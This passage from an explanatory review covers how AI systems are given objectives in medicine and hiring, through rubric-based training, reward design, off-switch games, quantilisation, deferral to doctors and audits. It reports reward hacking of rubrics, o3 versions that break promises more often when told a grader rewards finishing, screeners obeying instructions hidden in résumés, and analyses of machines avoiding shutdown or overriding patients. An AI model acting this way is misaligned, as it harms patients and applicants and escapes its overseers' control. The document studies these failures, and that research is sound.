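The three criteria for the baby would not penalise an answer that correctly recommends a doctor but adds a dangerous dose of paracetamol. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss such errors. They had a model insert one medical error into each of a set of answers to questions from HealthBench and two of its successors, changing nothing else. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. Yet both versions often received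 the same rubric score. In one example, a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score.

Rubrics caught errors mainly when a criterion stated the relevant fact. In a separate experiment with detailed rubrics, the researchers removed all the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest errors. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but someone has to think of an error before writing a criterion for it. In terms of construct validity, a rubric's content is always incomplete, because it can list the fairly small number of good points in an answer but not every possible mistake.

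### Higher scores and worse answers

A model in training can exploit these gaps by learning to score well on the criteria while defeating their purpose. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a grader that applies the rubric wrongly from a rubric that is itself inadequate. To study the first fault, they trained a model with a weak grader and had three stronger models check its marks. At each stage of training, they looked at the criteria the grader had just begun to mark as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Typically, the grader gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, for something the answer implied but did not state, or for only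 mentioning the right topic. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Better grading did not fix the second fault. When the three strong models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things to include, so adding material could raise an answer's score a lot and lower it only a little.

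*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points, which lets easy points make up for a missing decision. Suppose the baby's rubric also gave 2 points each for mentioning fluids, light clothing, a cool room and rest. An answer that mentioned all of these and the thermometer, but not a doctor, would score 11/18, or 0.61. A plain instruction to see a doctor today would score 7/18, or 0.39.

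When researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Length was not the whole problem, since shortening the answers by 42% did not improve the score on the physicians' criteria.

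The proposed remedy is to group the criteria and award a group's points only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it. In the example, one group could consist of recommending a doctor and avoiding ibuprofen, worth 7 + 5 = 12 points, and the other of the five tips on home care, worth 11. The plain instruction would then score 12/23, or 0.52, and the long answer that doesn't recommend a doctor would score 11/23, or 0.48. In the experiment, grouping the criteria and adding a clause to each group for serious failures raised the second score from 26.0 to 36.8, and the HealthBench score also rose, to 35.0. This improvement recovered well under half of the loss.

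Other remedies change the rubric or how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the criteria the model trains on keep changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, includes length limits in the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both tested fairly small models and relied mostly on other models, rather than patients or doctors, to judge the results. The damage also varied by subject. In creative writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) offers some evidence about a stronger system, GPT-5.5 Instant. A panel of physicians rated its answers above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time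 and internet access. This shows that a model can score well on rubrics and also satisfy doctors, but it doesn't show that training on rubrics is safe, because OpenAI describes using rubrics to measure its models and does not state whether it also uses them as rewards.

### Following the grader

Even a perfect rubric would not rule out goal misgeneralisation. A model that does whatever its grader rewards and one that does what its developers intended behave the same while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training.

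The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward honesty |
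|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points at the earlier stage of training and 78 at the later one. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents contrasted users with company leaders and did not mention the grader, the difference changed comparatively little over training.

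If medical models develop the same tendency, a high rubric score would show how they answer when a grader is likely to be checking, but might not show how they answer a patient. This is still a guess, because the tests covered only coding and honesty, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model.

### Judging fitness for a job

When an employer simply prompts a language model to screen applicants, the job description serves as a rubric without point values. To test such a screener, researchers need to know which applicant is better, but employers' records are an unreliable guide to this.

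Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by constructing pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They collected 186 real job advertisements and had language models write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. Removing some of these qualifications made the candidate worse, and adding some of the preferred ones made the candidate better. If a job requires Spanish and two years of sales experience, a candidate with both is better than an otherwise identical one without Spanish, whatever the employer thinks each is worth.

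Many of the nine models, from 2024 and 2025, picked the better candidate less than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96%, and larger and newer models generally did better. The models made more mistakes when the résumés were more alike. They also often picked one of two equally qualified candidates when they could have declared a tie. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured women and Black candidates.

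These pairs are easy cases, so a screener that fails on them has a serious fault, but passing is only weak evidence that it screens well. Most real choices are between applicants with different strengths, such as one who speaks Spanish and another with more experience, and the test doesn't cover those. It also depends on the advertisement listing the right requirements. If the call centre's advertisement included an unnecessary degree requirement, a screener could score 100% and still reject good people.

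*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) reports an audit that also looked at how employers set up their screeners. The audit tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 roles, using six ways of asking for a judgement. Fifteen experts checked the job descriptions and the intended ranking of the candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two résumés side by side, their order significantly changed its choice. The audit found little or no bias based on names.

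Roy and colleagues also tested whether people without authority could change the rules. For example, a recruiter may assess candidates, but only an HR administrator may waive a requirement. Objectives written in ordinary language are particularly vulnerable to unauthorised changes, because the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé reach the model as the same kind of text. Without explicit controls, the models followed about 65% of unauthorised requests from staff and about 96% of instructions inside résumés. Stating who had which permissions, and marking the résumé as evidence and not instructions, cut these figures to 1% and below 6%. Few of the résumés with hidden text described earlier contained commands, but applicants would have good reason to add them if an employer lacked these controls.

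### Principles or checklists

Developers can also train a model to follow a few broad principles, as in Constitutional AI, instead of specifying the right action in every situation. This only works if the model applies each principle correctly in each setting. Honesty requires different things in different professions. A doctor may occasionally withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer's first duty of honesty is to the court.

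Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tested 12 models on 107 scenarios based on professional codes in medicine, law, finance and national security. The models recommended actions that matched the codes 95.9% of the time, but only 46% of their answers gave the profession's own reason for the action. The study examined one value at a time (honesty, autonomy or confidentiality), so it doesn't show which value the models put first when two conflict.

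A second experiment varied the stakes while keeping the correct action the same. The models' actions matched the codes 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. Several models told patients about an omission with serious consequences but often kept quiet about a minor one, although the duty to be honest covered both. Llama 3.1 70B's match rate on these cases fell from 100% to 8.8%. On medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, because they disclosed information that the codes required them to protect. Higher stakes seem to have made the models more likely to disclose, whatever the rule was. No professionals checked the scenarios, and three language models did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain.

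A checklist could fix these particular faults with one line, such as "tells the patient about the error even if it did no harm", and would be easier to check. But precise wording does not guarantee consistent marks. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the wording and length of the criteria and answers explained only about 1% of the disagreement between physicians, although physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgement.

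The main advantage of a principle is that it covers mistakes nobody listed. "Avoid advice that could injure the patient" applies to a hundredfold overdose, provided the grader knows the normal dose. In Farrow and colleagues' experiments, results depended heavily on the grader's ability when the criteria were general, and much less when they were specific. Principles should therefore become more useful as graders improve.

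A grader can be given a detailed list of criteria and asked for one overall judgement. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, ahead of a weighted sum of the same criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same change recovered nearly 40% of the lost quality. But nobody can then see how much each criterion counted.

That drawback is probably acceptable in training, where developers can compare thousands of answers, but it is harder to defend to a rejected applicant who asks for a reason. Roy and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions. To give reliable reasons, the call centre could have the model mark each qualification separately, then use a fixed rule to turn the marks into a decision. The managers would then have to choose the points themselves.

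## Acting when the objective is in doubt

Whatever points the managers choose will be a guess at what they want, but an ordinary optimiser treats that guess as exact. Researchers have proposed several ways to make a system behave differently when the guess, or the data behind it, is likely to be wrong.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. It is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence about any others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a calculation. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights a designer wrote down and $w$ the weights the designer really intended. They assume that the written weights produce good behaviour, by the intended standard, in the setting where the designer tested them. Bayes' rule then gives

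$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ describes the average behaviour that the written weights produce in the test setting, $\beta$ is how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. If two sets of intended weights rate all behaviour in the test setting alike, the written reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

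In the main example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer thought about grass and dirt but forgot that there might be lava. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step loses the robot 1 point and it can take 4 steps across the lava or 10 around it. The written reward gives lava no weight. But the test setting contained no lava, so an intended weight of −20 or +20 for crossing it would fit the evidence just as well.

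| Route | If lava counts 0 | If lava counts −20 | If lava counts +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −24 | +16 | −4 | −24 |
| Around the lava | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximised the average reward would still cross the lava, because the possible errors cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava. In their simulations, this kept robots off the lava more often than following the reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and only received unfamiliar sensor readings. The method worked less well when software first sorted every patch of ground into one of the familiar types.

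A sepsis reward could have a similar gap if its designers worked from records without any pregnant patients and so left out harm to the fetus. A policy that followed the reward literally would dose a pregnant patient like anyone else, while a cautious one would look for doses that are acceptable under every plausible weight for that harm. The cautious approach works only if the system's data distinguish pregnant patients and its list of possible rewards includes something close to the right one.

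Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a reward can only be judged against an alternative. If the reference point is staying put, a robot in serious doubt will tend to stay put. Doing nothing is usually safe for a robot, but a patient in septic shock may die without treatment. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour from the designer's test setting. The nearest equivalent in a hospital would be usual care.

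The method avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. A robot that had never seen a pot of gold would walk around it, and a treatment system might reject a good new drug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea by having the designer choose between candidate reward functions.

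### Leaving the off switch alone

Assistance games never give the machine a reward to optimise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists their three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this set-up to ask when a machine would let people switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, which the machine doesn't know, and let switching off be worth 0. A person who always chooses correctly will allow the action only when $U$ is positive, so

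$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

A machine that is unsure of its objective can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person affected decide. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to chemotherapy being worth +10 to a patient and a 30% probability to it being worth −20. Starting treatment at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the patient decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the patient will refuse in the bad cases. The machine therefore has a reason to protect the patient's power to refuse.

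The argument holds only if the machine is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is reasonably good at choosing it. The machine's uncertainty shrinks as it learns more. The next table assumes that the patient makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Machine's confidence that the treatment suits the patient | Value of treating at once | Value of letting the patient decide |
|---|---|---|
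| 70% | 1.00 | 6.35 |
| 98% | 9.40 | 9.29 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 9.50 |

At 98% confidence, the machine's expected result is better if it overrides the patient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that machines should sometimes stop deferring, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a competent adult may refuse treatment even when the doctors are sure it is a mistake, so a patient's right to refuse should not depend on a machine's estimate. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Nayebi that instead uses a strict priority order to make machines accept correction, without requiring them to be uncertain about preferences.

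Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The usual defence, that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer, does not cover a machine that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a machine whose model of the possible rewards contains an error, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus, can ignore an instruction to shut down. A treatment system with such an error might attribute every refusal to the patient's confusion. Deliberately keeping the machine very uncertain is not a good solution, because it would make the machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

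*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a machine's best strategy can include avoiding shutdown when it has information the person lacks, even if the person is perfectly rational. It also finds that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information sometimes makes the machine defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game machine shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the machine has access to what the person has observed. This condition would often fail at a bedside, where a nurse can see that a patient looks grey and the machine cannot.

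*The Specification Trap* raises the more basic objection that an assistance game represents doubt about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. For the lymphoma patient who could not rank chemotherapy against going home, the machine would be estimating a value that does not exist. In hiring, the problem is who counts as "the human", because an applicant cannot switch off a ranking system that defers to the employer.

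Assistance games were mostly theoretical for years. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero (2025) as the first scalable method for them. AssistanceZero helped a Minecraft player without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals the player had. However, patients reveal their goals much less often than a Minecraft player, who does so by laying blocks.

### Picking at random from trusted actions

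Quantilisation is an alternative to maximising that needs no model of what anyone wants beyond the written objective. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at MIRI, a research institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer picks a set of trusted actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The system ranks these actions by the written objective and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$.

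If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the trusted behaviour, the system chooses $a$ with a probability $Q(a)$ of at most $D(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted behaviour. Nobody has to know what the harm is.

Suppose doctors are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 treatment plans, one of which causes the patient to lose several fingers. Let this harm be 100 on some scale, and suppose the objective doesn't count it. The doctors' expected harm is 100/1,000 = 0.1. With $q=0.1$, the system picks at random from the 100 plans that score best on the objective. If the harmful plan is among them, the system's expected harm is 100/100 = 1, ten times the doctors'. If the harmful plan scores best of all, a maximiser will choose it every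 time, for a harm of 100.

Caution lowers performance even when the objective is correct. In the earlier interview example, the call centre gained 1.02 standard deviations of performance by hiring the top 40 of its 2,000 applicants. The more cautious approach of drawing 40 at random from the top 200 would gain only 0.74.

That example treats hiring applicants at random as the trusted behaviour. Recruiters' past decisions would be a more natural choice, but using them builds the recruiters' prejudices into the guarantee. If 1% of past hires were over 60, a system with $q=0.1$ could raise the figure to at most 10%, and if none were, the system would never hire anyone over 60. Similarly, in medicine, the system can't recommend a treatment that no doctor in the records used. If doctors have long sent too few patients from some group to specialists, a guarantee of no more than ten times the existing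 harm does little to protect those patients.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of error. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. If 90% of doctors' plans include time to talk to the family, but the objective ignores this, the top-scoring tenth of plans could all leave it out. Carey proves that when the objective misses benefits like this, either plain imitation or plain optimisation can offer a better guarantee.

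Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, which involved a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball table. In all three, quantilisers did better than systems that optimised the flawed objective. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and with pinball, which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

Long treatments pose a further difficulty because, as MIRI notes, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. If the system picks each dose separately with $q=0.1$, a dangerous sequence of three doses can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it would be if doctors chose the doses. Choosing whole treatment plans at once would restore the limit of ten times, but a sepsis patient's condition changes too quickly for anyone to fix a plan in advance, so the system would have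 to choose among rules for responding to each change.

### Handing the case to a person

Hospitals more often deal with doubt by having the machine pass some cases to a doctor. The simplest rule is to pass on any case where the machine's confidence is below a threshold. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also takes into account how well the person would do. In its basic form, the system hands over case $x$ when

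$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) - k \;>\; P(\text{machine right} \mid x),$$

where $k$ is the cost of the person's time. Leaving that cost aside, if the machine has a 70% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and the doctor only 60%, the machine should keep it. If the machine has a 90% chance on another scan and the doctor 97%, the doctor should have that one. A threshold of 80% would get both cases wrong.

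The best evidence that dividing up cases can help comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans rated 10 and one read the rest, whereas two read every scan in the comparison group. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. In a 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues found that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the reduced reading does not seem to have led to more missed cancers. The trial does not show that a machine can safely decide alone, because a radiologist still read every scan. The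 radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, which may account for part of the gain.

Handing a case to a doctor does little good if the doctor just follows the AI system's advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave six written cases and optional advice from a language model to 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small and used written cases, but it suggests that a system should probably withhold its own guess when it hands over a case.

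The doctor may also get out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same months may have contributed to the drop, but a deferral rule based on doctors' past performance could become outdated.

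A limitation more relevant to the choice of objective is that learning to defer needs recorded outcomes to judge whether the system or the human expert was right. If the hospital trained the system on medical costs, as in the health-cost algorithm, it would decide for itself the cases of patients whose costs it predicted well, including those whose low costs hid serious illness. Its uncertainty estimates would cover its cost predictions, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict.

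### Interviewing people the model knows little about

So far, doubt has made the machine hold back, but in hiring it can be a reason to go ahead, because the employer learns from interviewing an unfamiliar kind of applicant. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

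The researchers built two models to choose whom to interview. Both predicted whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview, and both kept learning from new outcomes. The ordinary model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty,

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid x] + 1.96\,B(x),$$

where $B(x)$ is larger for applicants who differ more from those in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% and a $B$ of 0.02, and another has 9% and 0.05. Their scores are about 0.16 and 0.19, so the less familiar applicant gets the interview.

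| Who chose the interviewees | Share Black or Hispanic | Share women | Estimated share whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose people whom the company was much more likely to hire than those the recruiters chose. Compared with the recruiters, the ordinary model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it, although nobody had told it to increase diversity. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the share was 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

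The last column is an estimate because of selective labels. One of the three ways Li and colleagues approached this problem was to look only at people who were interviewed. In that group, high scores from either model went with a higher chance of being hired, while resembling the recruiters' usual picks did not. Another was to estimate results for everyone the models chose by giving more weight to interviewees who resembled the chosen applicants. This second method produced the figures in the table, and it assumes that recruiters knew nothing important about applicants that the data left out.

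The researchers could check that assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had some hidden insight, the strict ones should have picked better people than the lenient ones, but they didn't. The random assignment also let the researchers identify borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Among these, the company hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3% of the rest. That gap is much smaller than the one in the table, but the estimate relies less on guesses about what would have happened to people who never had an interview.

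The recruiters were also a weak benchmark, and the ordinary model did at least as well as the exploring one on hiring rates. The study is therefore better evidence that exploring does little harm than that it helps. Neither model visibly learned during the 16-month test, partly because the researchers could add outcomes only for people the company had actually interviewed. In a simulation where Black applicants' prospects steadily improved, the exploring model detected the change much sooner.

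"Hired" is itself a doubtful label, since it records what the company's interviewers liked. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the company's hires. The ratings showed no sign that the models' choices came at the expense of performance, but there were too few to be conclusive. Both the exploring model and learning to defer allow for uncertainty in the predictions but assume the target is right.

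### What caution needs and who pays for it

| Method | What someone must know in advance | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The setting the designer had in mind, and a list of possible rewards that includes roughly the right one | Patients miss a good treatment because it is new |
| Assistance games | How people's choices reflect what they want | People spend time answering, and sometimes choose badly |
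| Quantilisation | A set of actions that is acceptable on the whole | The best options become rarer, and people whom the old practice excluded stay excluded |
| Learning to defer | Correct outcomes, and how well people decide similar cases | Staff time, and longer waits for patients |
| Exploration | An outcome worth learning about | Some interviews go to weaker applicants, and stronger ones lose their place |

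Caution and exploration both often disadvantage people who had no part in choosing the approach. A hospital that avoids unfamiliar treatments protects itself from blame, but a patient for whom the usual treatment has failed may have wanted to take the risk. When a hiring system explores by interviewing applicants it is less sure about, other applicants lose interviews they would otherwise have had.

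How much harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can undo it, should therefore affect the choice. A wasted interview at the call centre takes perhaps an hour, and its managers know very little about the people they usually reject, so exploration suits them well. Giving a patient in septic shock an unusual dose to see what happens would be indefensible outside a trial with proper consent. Staying close to what doctors already do makes more sense there, provided someone has first checked which patients the doctors have been treating badly.

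## Checking and changing the objective in use

Testing a system before launch is not enough, because the people around it change what they do. Applicants learn what it rewards, and hospitals alter how they record illness. An objective that was a reasonable guess one year can be a poor one two years later, and the system will keep optimising for it until somebody notices and changes it.

### Independent measures and random audits

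The easiest check is to track an outcome that is not used in training. The call centre could count how often customers ring back about the same problem. If supervisors give new employees higher scores after the centre adopts its model, but more customers ring back, the model has probably learned to pick people whom supervisors like for reasons other than solving customers' problems. A hospital that rewards its sepsis system for survival could count how many survivors leave on dialysis.

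This check can't reveal a loss that nobody records. It also stops working if managers start paying staff based on the second measure, since staff could then log a repeat call as a new problem.

Outside tests have shown that at least one widely used medical tool performs worse than its developer claimed. In 2017 Epic, a large American medical-record software company, released a model that predicts sepsis and claimed it had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it before a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63 (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, *Against Predictive Optimization*, 2023). Kamran and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that the model did roughly no better than chance once they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Many hospitals would not have found this out themselves. Nong and colleagues, in *Health Affairs* (2025), found that 65% of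 American hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias.

In a random audit, a reviewer draws a sample of decisions and judges each case afresh. This can include people whom ordinary records leave out. The call centre could give practice calls to 100 of the 1,960 applicants it rejected. Even if none of them did well, about 3% of all the rejected applicants could still be good. That would be 58 people, more than the centre hires. It also helps not to announce the timing. The English hospitals that brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured waits could not have done so without knowing the week in advance.

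Auditors can catch false records and careless decisions, but they will miss a bad target if they use the same target themselves. For example, a reviewer who grades calls on speed will approve of a system that selects fast talkers.

### Trials with a comparison group

Neither check shows what would have happened without the system. To find out, an organisation can use the system for some randomly chosen cases and keep the old process for the rest. Supervisors should not know which process chose each employee, or their scores may reflect what they think of the software.

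Jabarian and Henkel ran a trial of this kind in 2025, with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. Retention is better evidence than job offers, which depend on the recruiters' judgement, but 30 days is a short time.

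The call centre is too small to copy this. It would need about 175 hires in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in performance. At 40 hires a year, that would take nearly nine years. A vendor with many clients could reach that number much faster. Even a large trial can miss rare harms, and a short one will end before applicants have learned to game the system.

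### A written record of the choice

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a public record of what a system optimises and why. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents this record as filling a gap left by "datasheets", which describe a system's data, and "model cards", which describe the trained model.

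A Reward Report has six sections:

1. System details, such as who runs the system and how to contact them.
2. The intent behind the objective, including known ways in which similar systems have gamed their rewards.
3. The people and institutions the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
4. The implementation, including how the designers measured each part of the reward and chose its weight.
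5. The evaluation, and how far it supports conclusions about real use.
6. Maintenance, with dates for review, events that trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes.

In the second section, designers also list "oversight metrics", which they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why they leave them out. In the fourth, the sepsis researchers would have had to justify counting one unit of lactate as much as about 12 points of organ failure. A rise in repeat calls could trigger an early review, as could a demand from a group of applicants whom the company has authorised to call for one.

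A record like this can expose a choice that nobody thought of as a choice. It can also show that the original reason no longer holds, for example because supervisors' scores were the only data available in 2020 but the centre now grades calls. It won't include problems its writers never imagined, and the writers can give a good justification for a bad target. Gilbert and colleagues' worked examples, which cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, show that people can fill in the form, but not that doing so improves the objective.

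### Contesting a decision

People affected by a decision often know something the designers don't. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a system that determined how much home care disabled people received. An assessor entered that one person had no foot problems, which was true because the person was an amputee. Anyone reviewing the case could have seen the mistake at once, but the software had no field for it.

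Wang and colleagues argue that a real right to contest requires an explanation, access to the data about oneself and somebody who can correct the result. Reviewing contested results takes time. If a tenth of the call centre's rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the total would be 49 hours.

Appeals work well for finding wrong facts and unusual cases but poorly for finding a bad target, because each applicant sees only one result and can't tell that the model marks down everybody who changed jobs often. The number of appeals also doesn't show how many mistakes there are, as the insurers' low appeal rates suggest. A reviewer who applies the same standard as the model will uphold its decision.

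### The case against ranking people by predictions

Wang and colleagues think that for one large class of systems, checks like these come too late. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person on the strength of the prediction. Their argument is that developers win acceptance for such systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that seven flaws undermine those promises:

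1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, since the people most at risk may not be those who would benefit most from help.
2. The target variable differs from the construct.
3. The people in the training data differ from the people the system judges.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, has reported AUCs from 0.68 to 0.81 across industries.
5. Errors fall unequally on different groups. If the groups have different underlying rates of the outcome, no adjustment can equalise every kind of error.
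6. Giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the time the system saves.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the system. Critics of a proposed American score for allocating kidneys objected that patients would have less reason to protect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would be more likely to get a transplant.

Wang and colleagues checked eight systems, including HireVue's and the health-cost algorithm, for each of the seven flaws and found some evidence in all 56 combinations. They conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, meaning that developers should have to justify them before use, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer. Where a system fails, they suggest alternatives such as simple published rules or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

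The evidence is less uniform than "all 56" implies. In 34 of the combinations it was partial or circumstantial, and sometimes came from a similar system. Wang and colleagues reasonably attribute this in part to companies' secrecy, but secrecy is not evidence of a flaw. They also chose the eight systems because their decisions were serious, so the sample provides little evidence about uses with lower stakes. They accept that the presumption should be weaker where less is at stake or people can go elsewhere. Job applicants usually can, though less easily if many employers buy the same software.

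The definition also excludes much current hiring software. A language model that compares a résumé with a job description does not predict anything about the applicant's future, so the critique does not cover it, even though it has several of the same flaws.

### Comparing systems with people

Human decision-makers have most of these flaws too. A recruiter also relies on proxies, learns only from people the company hired and can be fooled by a polished letter. In Li and colleagues' study of interview selection, either model would probably have done much better than the company's recruiters.

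Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the comparison between software and a lone human. They argue that organisations rarely leave important decisions to one person's judgement, and surround them with rules, reasons and appeals precisely because people are inconsistent and hard to understand. On this view, software that replaces the whole procedure has to meet the same standards. This describes courts and benefits offices well but overstates the safeguards in résumé screening, where applicants have seldom received reasons. Even there, software differs from a lone recruiter because an odd prejudice in a model affects every applicant, not just those one recruiter sees.

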